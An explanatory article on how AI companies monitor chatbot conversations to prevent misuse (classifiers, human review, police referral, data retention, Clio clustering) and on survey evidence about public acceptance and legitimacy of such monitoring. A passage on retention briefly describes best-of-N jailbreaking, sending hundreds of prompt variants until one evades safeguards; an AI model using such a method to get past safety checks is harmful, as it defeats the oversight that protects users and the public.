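# Public acceptance of AI providers monitoring users to prevent misuse

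## How AI providers monitor users, and how acceptance is measured

Provider monitoring is the scanning, reading and analysis of users' activity by the company that runs an AI system. Its main aim is to prevent misuse, meaning the use of an AI system to cause serious harm such as planned violence, fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) automatically scan conversations for signs of harm, and their staff read some of the flagged conversations. A user who breaks the rules may get a warning or lose the account, and in rare cases the company tells the police.

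Few researchers have asked people directly about AI monitoring, so the extent of public acceptance is not well known. Social scientists have, however, spent decades asking about cameras, phone records and internet surveillance by the state. Whether those findings apply to AI monitoring depends partly on what AI companies do, which varies more than the word "monitoring" suggests.

### What the companies look for

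The rules a company enforces cover more than misuse in the sense just given. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits attacks on power grids and water plants, malware, biological and chemical weapons, incitement to violence, the sexual exploitation of children, election disinformation and fraud. It also prohibits erotic chats, unattributed AI-assisted work, the resale of access to Claude, and "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring to enforce the whole policy. Someone who tells a pollster that they approve of scanning for bomb plots may not approve of scanning for plagiarism.

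Much of the misuse that AI companies report catching is organised. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. OpenAI's cases are similar. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes a crime network, reportedly based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to streamline its work, and accounts linked to the Chinese government that asked for proposals for social media monitoring systems. Lone users who write about hurting someone are harder to judge, because they may be planning an attack, writing a novel or simply upset.

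### One conversation, stage by stage

OpenAI has published the fullest account of the process, in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, read 27 public documents from six large US companies and found that only OpenAI disclosed both its procedure from detection to police report and its criteria for reporting. OpenAI wrote this account of itself, and its internal practice may differ.

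OpenAI says that one message can look harmless while the pattern in a long conversation, or across several conversations, looks worrying. In an invented example, a man who has been dismissed from his firm writes to ChatGPT on several evenings, complaining about his old manager and asking when the office opens, and some days later he mentions a rifle.

Automated detection comes first, and OpenAI names four kinds of tool. A classifier is a program trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It scores each new text, and the company decides how high a score must be to raise a flag. A low threshold catches more real plots but also flags more harmless text, such as crime novels. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. A company can use one to compare a whole conversation with its written rules, which helps when harmless wording appears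 in a worrying context. Hash matching reduces a file, such as an image, to a short string of characters called a hash, and looks for that string in a database of hashes from known illegal images. It cannot find an image that nobody has catalogued, so Anthropic also runs a classifier for new child abuse material. Hash matching still produced most of the child safety reports in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* for the first half of 2026. A blocklist, the crudest of the four, is a list of forbidden items such as words or web addresses. It ignores context, so it would treat the dismissed man's mention of a rifle the same as a deer hunter's.

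If one of these tools flags the man's conversation as potentially harmful, trained staff review it. OpenAI says that they assess the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time, because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. A flag on one message can therefore lead a stranger to read much more of the user's writing, but a reviewer who saw only the sentence about the rifle could hardly tell a threat from a short story. Reviewers work in secure systems with limited access and a duty of confidentiality. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review, or find that the user broke the rules.

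OpenAI revokes access immediately for a serious breach, and it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Anthropic says it may also respond less severely, by warning a user, slowing or limiting the service, or suspending the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that developers who connect their own software to Claude get warnings based on the level of violations across their entire account. One developer may therefore be warned about the conduct of many end users. Both companies accept appeals. A user banned by Anthropic can still log in to appeal, delete the account or export its data, with some restrictions. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026.

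The last stage is referral, in which a company reports a user to the police or another authority without being asked. When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It can do so even if the user has not specified a target, a method and a time, as OpenAI also told the Canadian government after the Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026. OpenAI may also alert the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress, and adult users can name a trusted contact to be alerted in similar situations. Cheon and colleagues distinguish these alerts from referrals because an alert mainly leads to care, whereas a referral can turn a conversation into evidence.

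### Three things that are easily confused with monitoring

The model itself issues refusals. If the dismissed man asks ChatGPT how to get a weapon past a metal detector, it can decline without any employee seeing the exchange, which may or may not be flagged. Anthropic also has real-time safeguards that block some outputs, and the company states that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Refusals limit what a user can get from the system, but the privacy objection is to monitoring, which gives the company knowledge about the user.

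Companies also use chats to train better models. Users can usually opt out of this, but opting out does not turn off monitoring. Google explains in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that it uses chats to protect "Google, our users and the public", with help from human reviewers, even when the "Keep activity" setting is off. Anthropic lets consumers decline to have their chats used to improve Claude, but according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, it may still use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers to improve its internal safety models. Users who opt out could easily believe, wrongly, that nobody can read their chats anymore.

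Answering a government request differs from making a referral because the state starts the process. Police who arrive with a warrant already suspect someone. Cheon and colleagues point out that in a referral, the company finds the conversation by its own criteria and then decides whether to hand it over. Reporting child sexual abuse material falls between the two. US law requires online providers to report it once they know of it, so the company finds the material, but the legislature has already decided that it must be reported.

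### How long flagged data last, and who may read them

When a consumer deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic ordinarily removes it from its storage within 30 days. If a safety system has flagged the conversation for a policy violation, however, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores, which are the numbers its automated systems assigned, for up to seven years, according to its *How long do you store my data?* page. The company may therefore spend five years holding a record that a machine judged a conversation harmful, after deleting the text anyone would need to check that judgment.

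Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can choose a shorter or longer period. If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. It does not distinguish between reviews for quality and reviews for safety. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. Temporary chats stay with the account for 72 hours. Both companies reserve the right to keep some data longer than these limits to fight abuse.

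Business customers used to have a stronger option, zero data retention, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts and outputs. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default required 30 days of storage for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. Each variation looks like a single odd request, but the attack is unmistakable when they are viewed together. Espionage and extortion campaigns also show up only across many requests.

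The access rules for this stored data are the most specific that Anthropic has published. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records every access. Some customers still objected to leaving data with Anthropic, or at least had legal duties that made it difficult. The company is introducing a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily return to zero retention for some models in the meantime, though real-time classifiers still check all traffic. Since scanning can continue without storage, a person could reasonably accept scanning but reject storage.

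### Patterns across many conversations

A company can also study conversations in bulk without having staff read each one. Anthropic introduced a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. It has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according to a later note on the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Anthropic wanted to learn what people use Claude for, much as Google's published trends show what people search for, and to spot abuse. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) reported that the tool could detect new malicious users and that Anthropic had used it to monitor queries about elections.

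Clio has four main steps. First, a language model extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns, and is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details. The system then groups similar conversations. According to the research paper *Clio* (2024), it converts a facet such as the topic into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then applies k-means clustering, which picks a number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. Next, another model writes a summary of each group. Finally, an "auditor" model grades the summary for privacy from 1 (includes names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (includes only general details). Analysts see a map of the groups, from broad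 headings such as writing assistance to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy.

One safeguard also limits what the tool can find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how to extract private information from such summaries, notes that Clio discards groups with few chats or few users, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. A campaign that sends thousands of similar prompts will form its own group. The chats of the man with the rifle probably will not, and may instead be placed in a large group about trouble at work. For lone users, this sort of analysis cannot replace scanning individual conversations.

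Its privacy protection is also a matter of good engineering more than of proof. *Urania* (2025), a research paper that proposes a stricter alternative, calls Clio's protections heuristic: they are sensible measures with no mathematical guarantee behind them. The alternative rests on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what comes out. In the standard definition, a method M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

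Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding one record can raise the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 1.105, so an outsider who reads the result learns almost nothing about whether that record was included. Clio's designers had written that such guarantees are hard to apply to a system that produces rich text descriptions. The *Urania* researchers built a simplified copy of Clio for comparison because Anthropic has not released its implementation.

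Anthropic promises stronger privacy protections for research than it could for enforcement. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses an individual's behaviour. Those assurances concern research. To ban the people behind a suspicious pattern, a company needs some way to trace the pattern to their accounts. The two uses also partly overlap. When outside partners ran their own studies with the tool, by then renamed, some results revealed rule violations, and Anthropic removed descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards before it shared the data.

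### Identity checks and vetted access

Some monitoring exists because the company does not know who is asking. A request to find flaws in network software may come from an attacker or from the engineer repairing it, and a filter based only on the text has to treat both the same way. Anthropic addresses this by vetting users. Security professionals and life scientists can apply for access with adjusted safeguards through programs for each field. Anthropic also offers its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has extra restrictions and is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to approved partners.

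Users who pass vetting should have fewer requests blocked and fewer mistaken flags, but their data is not stored any less. The 30-day rule in Anthropic's policy also applies to Mythos, and the temporary zero-retention option covers only Fable models. Through vetting, the company also learns whose conversations it holds. Under the changes in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, in force since July 2026, it may ask ordinary consumers to confirm their age or identity too. A verified identity makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but it also links any flag, deserved or not, to a real person.

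### Contextual integrity

The theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in works of 2004 and 2010, gives a way to compare how these practices move information. It holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its context, not on whether the information stays secret. A patient can tell a doctor private facts because the norms of medicine allow it, but passing the same facts to an employer would violate those norms. Cheon and colleagues, who apply the theory to police referrals, describe each flow by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about (the subject), the type of information, and the condition of transfer, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty. Changing any of these elements creates a new flow, which needs its own justification.

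When the dismissed man types his complaint, he is the sender and the chatbot is the recipient. The subjects are the man and his former manager, who has not consented. The information consists of thoughts and questions, which he shares to get an answer. During detection the text stays inside the company, but the company now uses it to look for danger. In human review a person reads it. In a referral the police receive it, perhaps with his account details. If prosecutors later use it in court, the purpose changes again, from preventing harm to punishing him. The single survey question "Do you accept AI monitoring?" therefore combines at least four questions, about detection, human review, referral and use in court.

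Applying the theory requires knowing what the norms are, and for chatbots they have not settled. Cheon and colleagues start from the principle that a company should use conversations only to provide answers unless it can justify something more. They acknowledge that this is their own moral choice and not a norm they observed among users. They compare AI chats to therapy, social media and email. People confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, but it is not bound by professional secrecy. The company stores and scans the text like a social media post, though users did not write it for others to read. The chat is private like an email, but no human is at the other end. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a therapist will probably expect stricter rules than someone who thinks of it as a website, and surveys are needed to find out how people see it. In an early study, Tran and colleagues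 (2025) found that chatbot users' acceptance of disclosure to third parties depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details.

### Four ways to measure acceptance

Acceptance here means what people say they approve of or tolerate, or what their behaviour suggests, and each method measures a different aspect of it. An opinion poll puts the same questions to a representative sample, so it can estimate what share of a country's adults approve of provider monitoring at a given moment. It is weaker at explaining their reasons, and wording can change the result considerably, since "scanning chats to prevent terrorism" and "reading private conversations" may describe the same practice. A factorial vignette study is better at finding what drives a judgment. Researchers write a short case and randomly vary details such as who reads the chat, what the system suspected,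 who checks the reviewer and what the user learns afterwards. With three versions of each of these four details there are 3⁴ = 81 possible cases, of which each respondent rates a few. Because the details are assigned at random, the difference in average ratings between cases with and without an outside check estimates the effect of that check. But ratings don't force a trade-off, so a respondent can ask for perfect safety and perfect privacy together. A choice experiment makes people pick between packages, such as a free chatbot that stores flagged chats for two years and one at five dollars a month that deletes them after 30 days. From many such choices researchers can estimate how much of one thing people would give up for another, though the money is usually imaginary and real choices may differ. In a citizens' deliberation, a small group, often drawn by lot, spends days hearing experts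 and critics and debating before it makes recommendations. This can show what people conclude once they understand what a flag is and who reads it, which few poll respondents do. But a few dozen well-briefed citizens are a poor guide to what the public thinks today, and the choice of experts can bias the outcome.

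## Acceptance, resignation and legitimacy

Even if 70% of adults said in a careful poll that they accept provider monitoring, there would be good reasons to doubt that most people accept it, and that a majority's acceptance would make it legitimate. A company could use such a poll to argue that its monitoring is legitimate because most people accept it and what most people accept is legitimate. This argument is valid, meaning that anyone who grants both premises must also grant the conclusion.

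### How the three notions come apart

Monitoring is legitimate if good reasons, fair procedure and law support it, regardless of public opinion. Resignation means putting up with data collection because one sees no way to prevent it. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe it as the condition of people who want to control the information that companies have about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to consumer surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Privacy settings may be an example. A user who opts out of having her chats used for training and then learns that staff can still read flagged ones has some reason to stop bothering with settings.

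Acceptance, resignation and legitimacy can each occur without the others. A narrow, lawful and well-supervised scan for known images of child abuse might be legitimate but unpopular with users of a service that had advertised total privacy. Users who love a chatbot might not mind learning that the company illegally keeps chats it had promised to delete, in which case they would be accepting an illegitimate practice. A nurse whose hospital makes her write up her notes with a chatbot may hate the idea of strangers reading them but keep using it because the alternative is another job. She is resigned to the monitoring, but we can't infer from this whether it is justified.

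Pollsters cannot easily tell the nurse from a contented user. If they ask her whether the monitoring is acceptable, she may well tick "somewhat acceptable" because she does put up with it. Most users probably accept monitoring in this weak sense, since they keep using chatbots. A majority's acceptance would be a fairly good reason to call the monitoring legitimate if it meant informed approval by people who could have refused. The argument seems convincing only if "accept" has the weak sense in the premise that most users accept monitoring and the strong sense in the premise that their acceptance makes it legitimate.

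### What people approve of, and what they know

Surveys find little active approval of government monitoring. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a poll of 1,003 US adult citizens, only 6% thought it always acceptable for the government to monitor private social media messages, probably the listed item most like a chatbot conversation. Another 55% thought it acceptable only when the person is under investigation for a crime, and 29% thought it never acceptable. An AI company scans everyone's conversations before anyone is under suspicion, so most people would reject the practice if they held companies to the same standard. They may judge companies less strictly, since a company checking its own service for fraud can seem less threatening than the FBI. In the same poll, though, 62% said technology companies have a greater obligation to protect their customers' privacy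 than to help the government fight terrorism and crime, and 20% said the opposite.

People are more favourable to monitoring when it targets suspects. Three quarters of YouGov's respondents accepted government monitoring of suspected terrorists' online activity, and 69% accepted it for suspected domestic extremists, but only 24% accepted it for "U.S. citizens". People who approve of watching suspects may not have considered that a provider finds them by scanning everyone. A company that asked whether it should look out for terrorists would get strong approval, but that approval would not cover most of its monitoring.

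Many people also don't know what happens to their chats. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,944 US adults on six facts about how companies store, review and disclose AI chats, including that employees can review them. Of all respondents, 43% knew none of the six, as did a third of those who called themselves active AI users. Only 25% knew that the police or a court can subpoena a chat. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and runs a rival chat service, and it did not weight its results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture.

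Research on the wider internet supports this. In *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) gave 2,014 adults 17 true-or-false statements about online data and the rules governing it. About 77% got nine or fewer right, and only 44% knew that a website with a privacy policy can still share their information without permission. People cannot approve of human review if they do not know it happens, so a large part of any apparent majority for provider monitoring may have no view of it.

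### Resignation in numbers

Marketers and many academics long had different explanations for why people who say they value privacy give their data away. Marketers said that people trade data for benefits and think the exchange is fair, while the academics said that people don't understand what they are giving up. In 2015, *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, proposed that a majority are resigned to giving up their data.

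The researchers asked 1,506 internet users by telephone whether they agreed with two statements, mixed in with others to hide the connection. One was that the respondent wanted control over what marketers could find out about them online, and the other was that they had come to accept having little such control. The researchers counted anyone who agreed with both as resigned. They also offered an imaginary deal in which the respondent's usual supermarket gives discounts in exchange for collecting information about all their purchases. Turow and colleagues repeated the exercise in their 2022 survey.

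| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Want control over what marketers learn | 84% | 91% |
| Say they have little control | 65% | 79% |
| Resigned (agree with both) | 58% | 74% |
| Would take the supermarket deal | 43% | 47% |
| Resigned, among those who would take it | 57% | 81% |

In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, Turow reports a large increase in resignation between 2015 and 2022. Part of the increase may come from changes in method. The 2015 interviews were by telephone, whereas nearly everyone in 2022 answered online. The wording in the tables of results also changed, from coming to "accept" that one has little control to coming to "believe" it, and it is easier to believe this than to accept it.

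The measure also has a more basic limit, which is that it measures powerlessness well but shows less about what people would choose if they had the power. Nearly everyone wants control, so the share who are resigned (74% in 2022) must be close to the share who feel they have little control (79%). Someone can want control over what marketers learn, feel that they have none, and sincerely approve of scanning chats for bomb plots. Neither survey asked about AI companies or about monitoring to prevent harm.

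In 2015, resigned people were no more likely than others to accept the supermarket deal (the correlation was −0.01), while people who thought such trades fair were much more likely to (0.56). Resigned people made up 57% of those who accepted, close to their 58% share of everyone surveyed. In 2022, the published percentages imply that about half of resigned people accepted the deal, compared with roughly a third of the rest. The evidence that resignation makes people hand over data is therefore mixed, but there is much stronger evidence that handing over data is a poor sign of approval. In 2015, 40% of those who would take the discounts also rejected the idea that a store may use its information to build a picture of them, even in return for better service.

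Better information could make people more resigned. In 2015 the people who knew most about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned. In 2022, 84% of those with more than a bachelor's degree were resigned, compared with 70% of those with a high school education or less. Turow and colleagues found that only 5% of adults both passed the knowledge test and were not resigned. An AI company that explained its monitoring clearly but gave users no choice about it might turn uninformed users into resigned ones.

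*Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow and colleagues, 2023) concludes that this use is illegitimate because Americans cannot meaningfully consent to it. Its standard comes from medical ethics, where a patient's consent counts only if the patient understands the procedure and is free to refuse it. This is a strong objection to any company that defends monitoring by pointing to its terms of service. *How Americans View Data Privacy* (McClain, Faverio and colleagues, 2023), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 adults, found that 56% of Americans often or always click "agree" without reading a privacy policy, and that 69% see these policies as just something to get past.

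But monitoring isn't illegitimate just because nobody consented to it. Banks check transfers for fraud whether or not their customers agree, and few people think this is wrong. If an AI company justifies scanning by the law or by the harm it prevents, its argument doesn't depend on consent, so surveys showing that users are resigned to monitoring don't refute it. Those surveys are still evidence against the idea that users are content. In 2022, 79% of respondents said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how digital companies use personal information, which suggests they were unhappy with the existing arrangement.

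### How events and elections move opinion

Even informed and willing acceptance may not last. In 1997 the Pew Research Center found that 29% of Americans thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. The share was 55% in the days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but had fallen to 40% by 2011.

Opinion moved the other way after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), showing among other things that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Pew had asked since 2004 whether people worried more that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties or that they had not gone far enough to protect the country. In 2010, "not far enough" led by 47% to 32%. In July 2013, "too far" led for the first time, by 47% to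 35%. After the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino in late 2015, "not far enough" led again that December, by 56% to 28%.

Acceptance of government surveillance also depends on who is president. In a January 2006 poll by ABC News and the Washington Post, under George W. Bush, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats said it was acceptable for the NSA to listen in on terrorism suspects without court approval. In June 2013, under Barack Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats told Pew that they accepted the agency's tracking of phone records. The two questions described different programs, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the wording is unlikely to explain why Democrats became the more accepting party.

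Similarly, McClain and colleagues found that the share of Americans concerned about how the government uses the data it collects about them rose from 64% in 2019 to 71% in 2023. Almost all of the increase came from Republicans, whose share rose from 63% to 77%, while Democrats stayed level (66% and 65%). Tech Brew's *Americans think AI is bad news for data privacy* pointed out that the presidency had changed hands in between.

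The presidency changed hands again in 2025, and newer polls show Democrats as the more suspicious party. In June 2026, 59% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans told YouGov that the government goes too far in collecting phone and internet data to fight terrorism. Overall, 48% thought so, up from 43% in YouGov (2025), but each poll had a margin of error of about four points, so the rise could be chance. The share willing to give up privacy for less crime and terrorism has varied more, from 35% in March 2017 to 42% in 2025 and 34% in 2026. Democrats have also become the less confident party on AI regulation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

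The party gap does not appear on every question. In a March 2026 poll for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, 74% of adults were concerned about the privacy and security of personal data held by government agencies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that this concern cut across party lines. Because the question covered security as well as privacy, the answers may partly reflect worry about hackers, which has little to do with which party holds the presidency.

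Distrust of companies also changes over time. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters now consider Big Tech a greater threat to the country than big government, while 47% consider government the greater threat. In 2019, 35% named technology companies and 58% named the government.

This instability is a practical problem for provider monitoring because records can outlast the public attitudes of the time. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation's classification scores for longer than a presidential term. A user who is comfortable with the company reporting dangerous people to the authorities may be thinking of the authorities now in office. People also distinguish between agencies under the same president. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 16% of Democrats said that technology companies should never share customers' data with the FBI on request,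 and 45% said this about Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

Shifts in public opinion are also a reason to doubt that whatever most people accept is legitimate. If it were, an unchanged surveillance program could have become legitimate in September 2001, lost its legitimacy in the summer of 2013 and regained it two years later. It is more natural to say that the program was justified or unjustified all along, and that people changed their minds about it.

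### Two thought experiments about majorities

Suppose an AI company scans only the chats of one religious group, and a poll finds that 60% of adults approve. If the group makes up 5% of adults, all of its members could object without changing that result, and nobody who approved would have their own chats scanned. The argument from acceptance implies that this policy is legitimate, but hardly anyone would agree that it is.

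One explanation is that rights such as equal treatment and freedom of religion are worth having because they hold even when the majority would rather they didn't, so a majority vote cannot cancel them. Another is that approval from people who don't carry a burden is weak evidence that the burden is reasonable. Either explanation can apply without the other, since a policy might violate everybody's rights equally, or burden one group heavily without violating any right.

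Respondents to a 2026 YouGov survey were more willing to accept government monitoring of some groups' online activity than of US citizens' in general. While 24% considered it acceptable to monitor US citizens in general, 36% considered it acceptable to monitor Muslims, and 45% considered that unacceptable. For people with mental illness, 41% accepted monitoring and 38% did not. Among Republicans, 64% accepted it. Some people with mental illness will be using chatbots for emotional support, as one in ten US adults told Gottfried and colleagues they do.

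A defender could amend the argument so that monitoring is legitimate only if a majority in every affected group accepts it. This deals with the religious case. But fraudsters are an affected group too, and few people would say that fraud detection needs their approval. The defender would therefore have to specify which groups deserve a veto, presumably those whose members have done nothing to attract suspicion, and that requires a judgment about fairness that polls can't settle.

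The amendment also makes the premise about acceptance harder to satisfy, even for monitoring that applies to everyone. McClain and colleagues found that 55% of adults think it acceptable for the police, in a criminal investigation, to require third parties to hand over people's private chats, messages or calls. The figure was 57% among White adults and 44% among Black adults. In the same survey, 10% of White adults were very worried about law enforcement monitoring what they do online, compared with about 20% of Black, Hispanic and Asian adults. A company that quoted only the overall 55% would be accurate but would omit the lower acceptance among the people with the most reason to expect trouble from the police.

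A lack of objections doesn't show that people accept a practice, because they may not know about it. A company that read everyone's chats in complete secrecy would receive no complaints. If that counted as acceptance, disclosure could only reduce it, and any rule under which hiding a practice makes it more legitimate must be wrong. Few people seem to know that AI providers' staff can read chats, so the lack of protest against monitoring today is poor evidence of acceptance.

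The company might reply, perhaps correctly, that users would agree if they knew. If it is confident of that, it loses little by telling them. In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while the principle behind it stayed secret. A company can pass this test without publishing its exact thresholds or blocklists, which would help attackers. But it has to be able to announce the principle, for instance that it scans all chats for planned violence and that staff read those it flags, without objections forcing it to stop.

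### Beetham's conditions and Tyler's finding

The political theorist David Beetham offered a fuller account in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). He argued that power is legitimate to the extent that it meets three conditions. Those who hold it must have acquired it and must use it according to established rules. The rules must be justifiable by beliefs that the powerful and their subordinates share, for example about what serves the common interest. And the subordinates must show their consent through actions such as voting or entering into an agreement. Beetham was arguing against a tradition going back to the sociologist Max Weber, in which power counts as legitimate when people believe that it is. He objected that, under this definition, a clever publicist could manufacture legitimacy.

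Provider monitoring meets these conditions unevenly. A company meets the first if it enforces its published policy within the law, but not if it quietly searches for things the policy does not mention. Shared beliefs probably support scanning for bomb plots, because users want to prevent bombings as much as the company does. They support scanning for people who resell chatbot access much less, because that mainly serves the company. Signing up is an action that could express consent, but the surveys on unread policies and resignation suggest that it expresses very little.

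Beetham's account also explains what is wrong in both thought experiments. The religious group would not share the belief that it alone deserves suspicion, so the policy cannot be justified to the people it targets. Users who don't know about secret monitoring cannot do anything that expresses consent to it. A harder case is a minority that has grown up believing it deserves to be watched. The majority could then appeal to a shared belief, and Beetham's conditions might be met. Anyone who objected to the monitoring would have to appeal to rights that people hold regardless of what they were brought up to believe.

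The psychologist Tom Tyler studied what makes people see an authority as legitimate. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. People who felt that the police and courts deserved obedience were more likely to obey the law, even after he controlled for how likely they thought they were to be caught. That feeling depended more on whether the authorities had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. Fair treatment included a chance to give their side, a neutral decision and politeness.

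If the same holds for AI companies, users who are wrongly banned but get a reason and a real appeal may go on supporting the system. The number of bans Anthropic reverses on appeal suggests that many users are wrongly banned. But Tyler's subjects were judging encounters with officers and judges, and most people whose chats a company scans are never flagged, so they have no such encounter to judge. It is also unclear whether fair treatment causes people to obey the law. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that research had not established this, since people who already trust the police may judge their treatment more kindly.

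Tyler's finding also concerns perceived legitimacy, so it can explain why people keep consenting, but it doesn't show that they should. A company could design an appeals process that feels respectful but changes nothing. Users might be satisfied with it, but their satisfaction would not justify the monitoring any more than the silence of people who don't know they are monitored does.

### Why consent still matters

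Even if polls cannot settle what is legitimate, public opinion still matters. Somebody has to decide which reasons for monitoring are good enough, and people disagree about how much privacy they would give up to prevent an attack. Leaving the decision to the company's safety staff, or to philosophers, would give a few people power over hundreds of millions of users who never chose them. In a democracy, people who must live under a rule have a claim to a say in it, even when others know more about the subject. Their objections are also useful evidence. For example, a company designing a referral policy would want to know that Black Americans worry more about police monitoring, whether or not this changes the majority's view.

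The argument from acceptance therefore needs a more modest second premise: people's acceptance of monitoring counts in its favour, within the limits that rights set, when they understand it, could realistically refuse or change it, and bear its burdens alongside everyone else. If a single poll showed 70% approval, one would still need to know what those respondents thought they were approving, whether they had given up on any alternative, and how the answers differed between groups.

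Elections and legislation are also better ways for democracies to express consent than opinion polls, because people have to argue in public and can reverse a decision later. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records went through this process only after Snowden disclosed it, since voters could neither approve of nor object to a secret program. In 2015, after two years of public debate, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection. The phone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court's approval to search them.

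## Whether people trade privacy for security

The usual explanation of why people accept surveillance is that they trade some privacy for some security. Governments rely on this idea when they ask for new powers, and *The power of a promise* (Antoine, 2022) describes how they use the promise of security to win public support. An AI company offers its users the same trade when it defends scanning everyone's chats by pointing to the attacks it has prevented.

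### The trade-off model

Social scientists call this the trade-off model. It has three premises: more security costs privacy, people choose a point somewhere between the two, and greater fear moves that point towards security. A little algebra shows what they imply. Let x be the amount of monitoring, b(x) the harm it prevents and c(x) the privacy it costs. Let f stand for how much a person fears the harm and p for how much she cares about privacy. According to the model, she prefers the x that gives the highest value of

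U(x) = f × b(x) − p × c(x).

Suppose that each extra piece of monitoring prevents a little less harm than the one before and takes away at least as much privacy. She then wants more monitoring until the privacy she would lose from the next piece matters to her as much as the harm it would prevent. This happens when f × b′(x) = p × c′(x), where b′ and c′ are the rates at which b and c grow. If an attack makes her more afraid, f rises, and she wants more monitoring. But someone who thinks that monitoring catches nobody sets b(x) to zero and wants none, however large f is. So even the simplest form of the model doesn't imply that frightened people will accept unlimited monitoring.

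### Whether security has to cost privacy

The first premise is only sometimes true as a claim about technology. A company that starts logging every time an employee opens a user's chat protects privacy and still catches as many criminals. Storing chats that the company never examines reduces users' privacy without making anyone safer. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Nothing to Hide* (2011) that defenders of surveillance tend to compare a program with no program, when the real choice is often whether to run the program with safeguards or without them.

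Vincenzo Pavone and Sara Degli Esposti (2012) concluded that the public does not see itself as trading privacy for security. They analysed focus groups and questionnaires from PRISE, an earlier European project on security technologies, and found two outlooks. Some participants distrusted the government's intentions and expected the technologies to invade their privacy without making them safer. Others trusted political institutions and expected to be safer without losing any privacy.

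This finding is a serious objection to the idea that supporters of surveillance knowingly gave up privacy for security. It is a weaker objection to the algebra, which allows people to hold different beliefs about b(x) and c(x). The trusting participants put the harm near zero, the distrustful ones put the benefit near zero, and each group reached the conclusion that the model predicts for people with those beliefs. But the finding does undermine the assumption that everybody sees the same harms and benefits and only weighs them differently. This matters in practice because a user who thinks that scanning chats catches nobody will not change her mind when she hears that attacks are more common than she thought.

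*Wanting it all* (Cayford, Pieters and van Gelder, 2019) surveyed Dutch students and their parents over three years and also found no sign of a trade-off. Respondents expected surveillance technology to be effective, affordable and respectful of privacy all at once, but they didn't have to choose between these.

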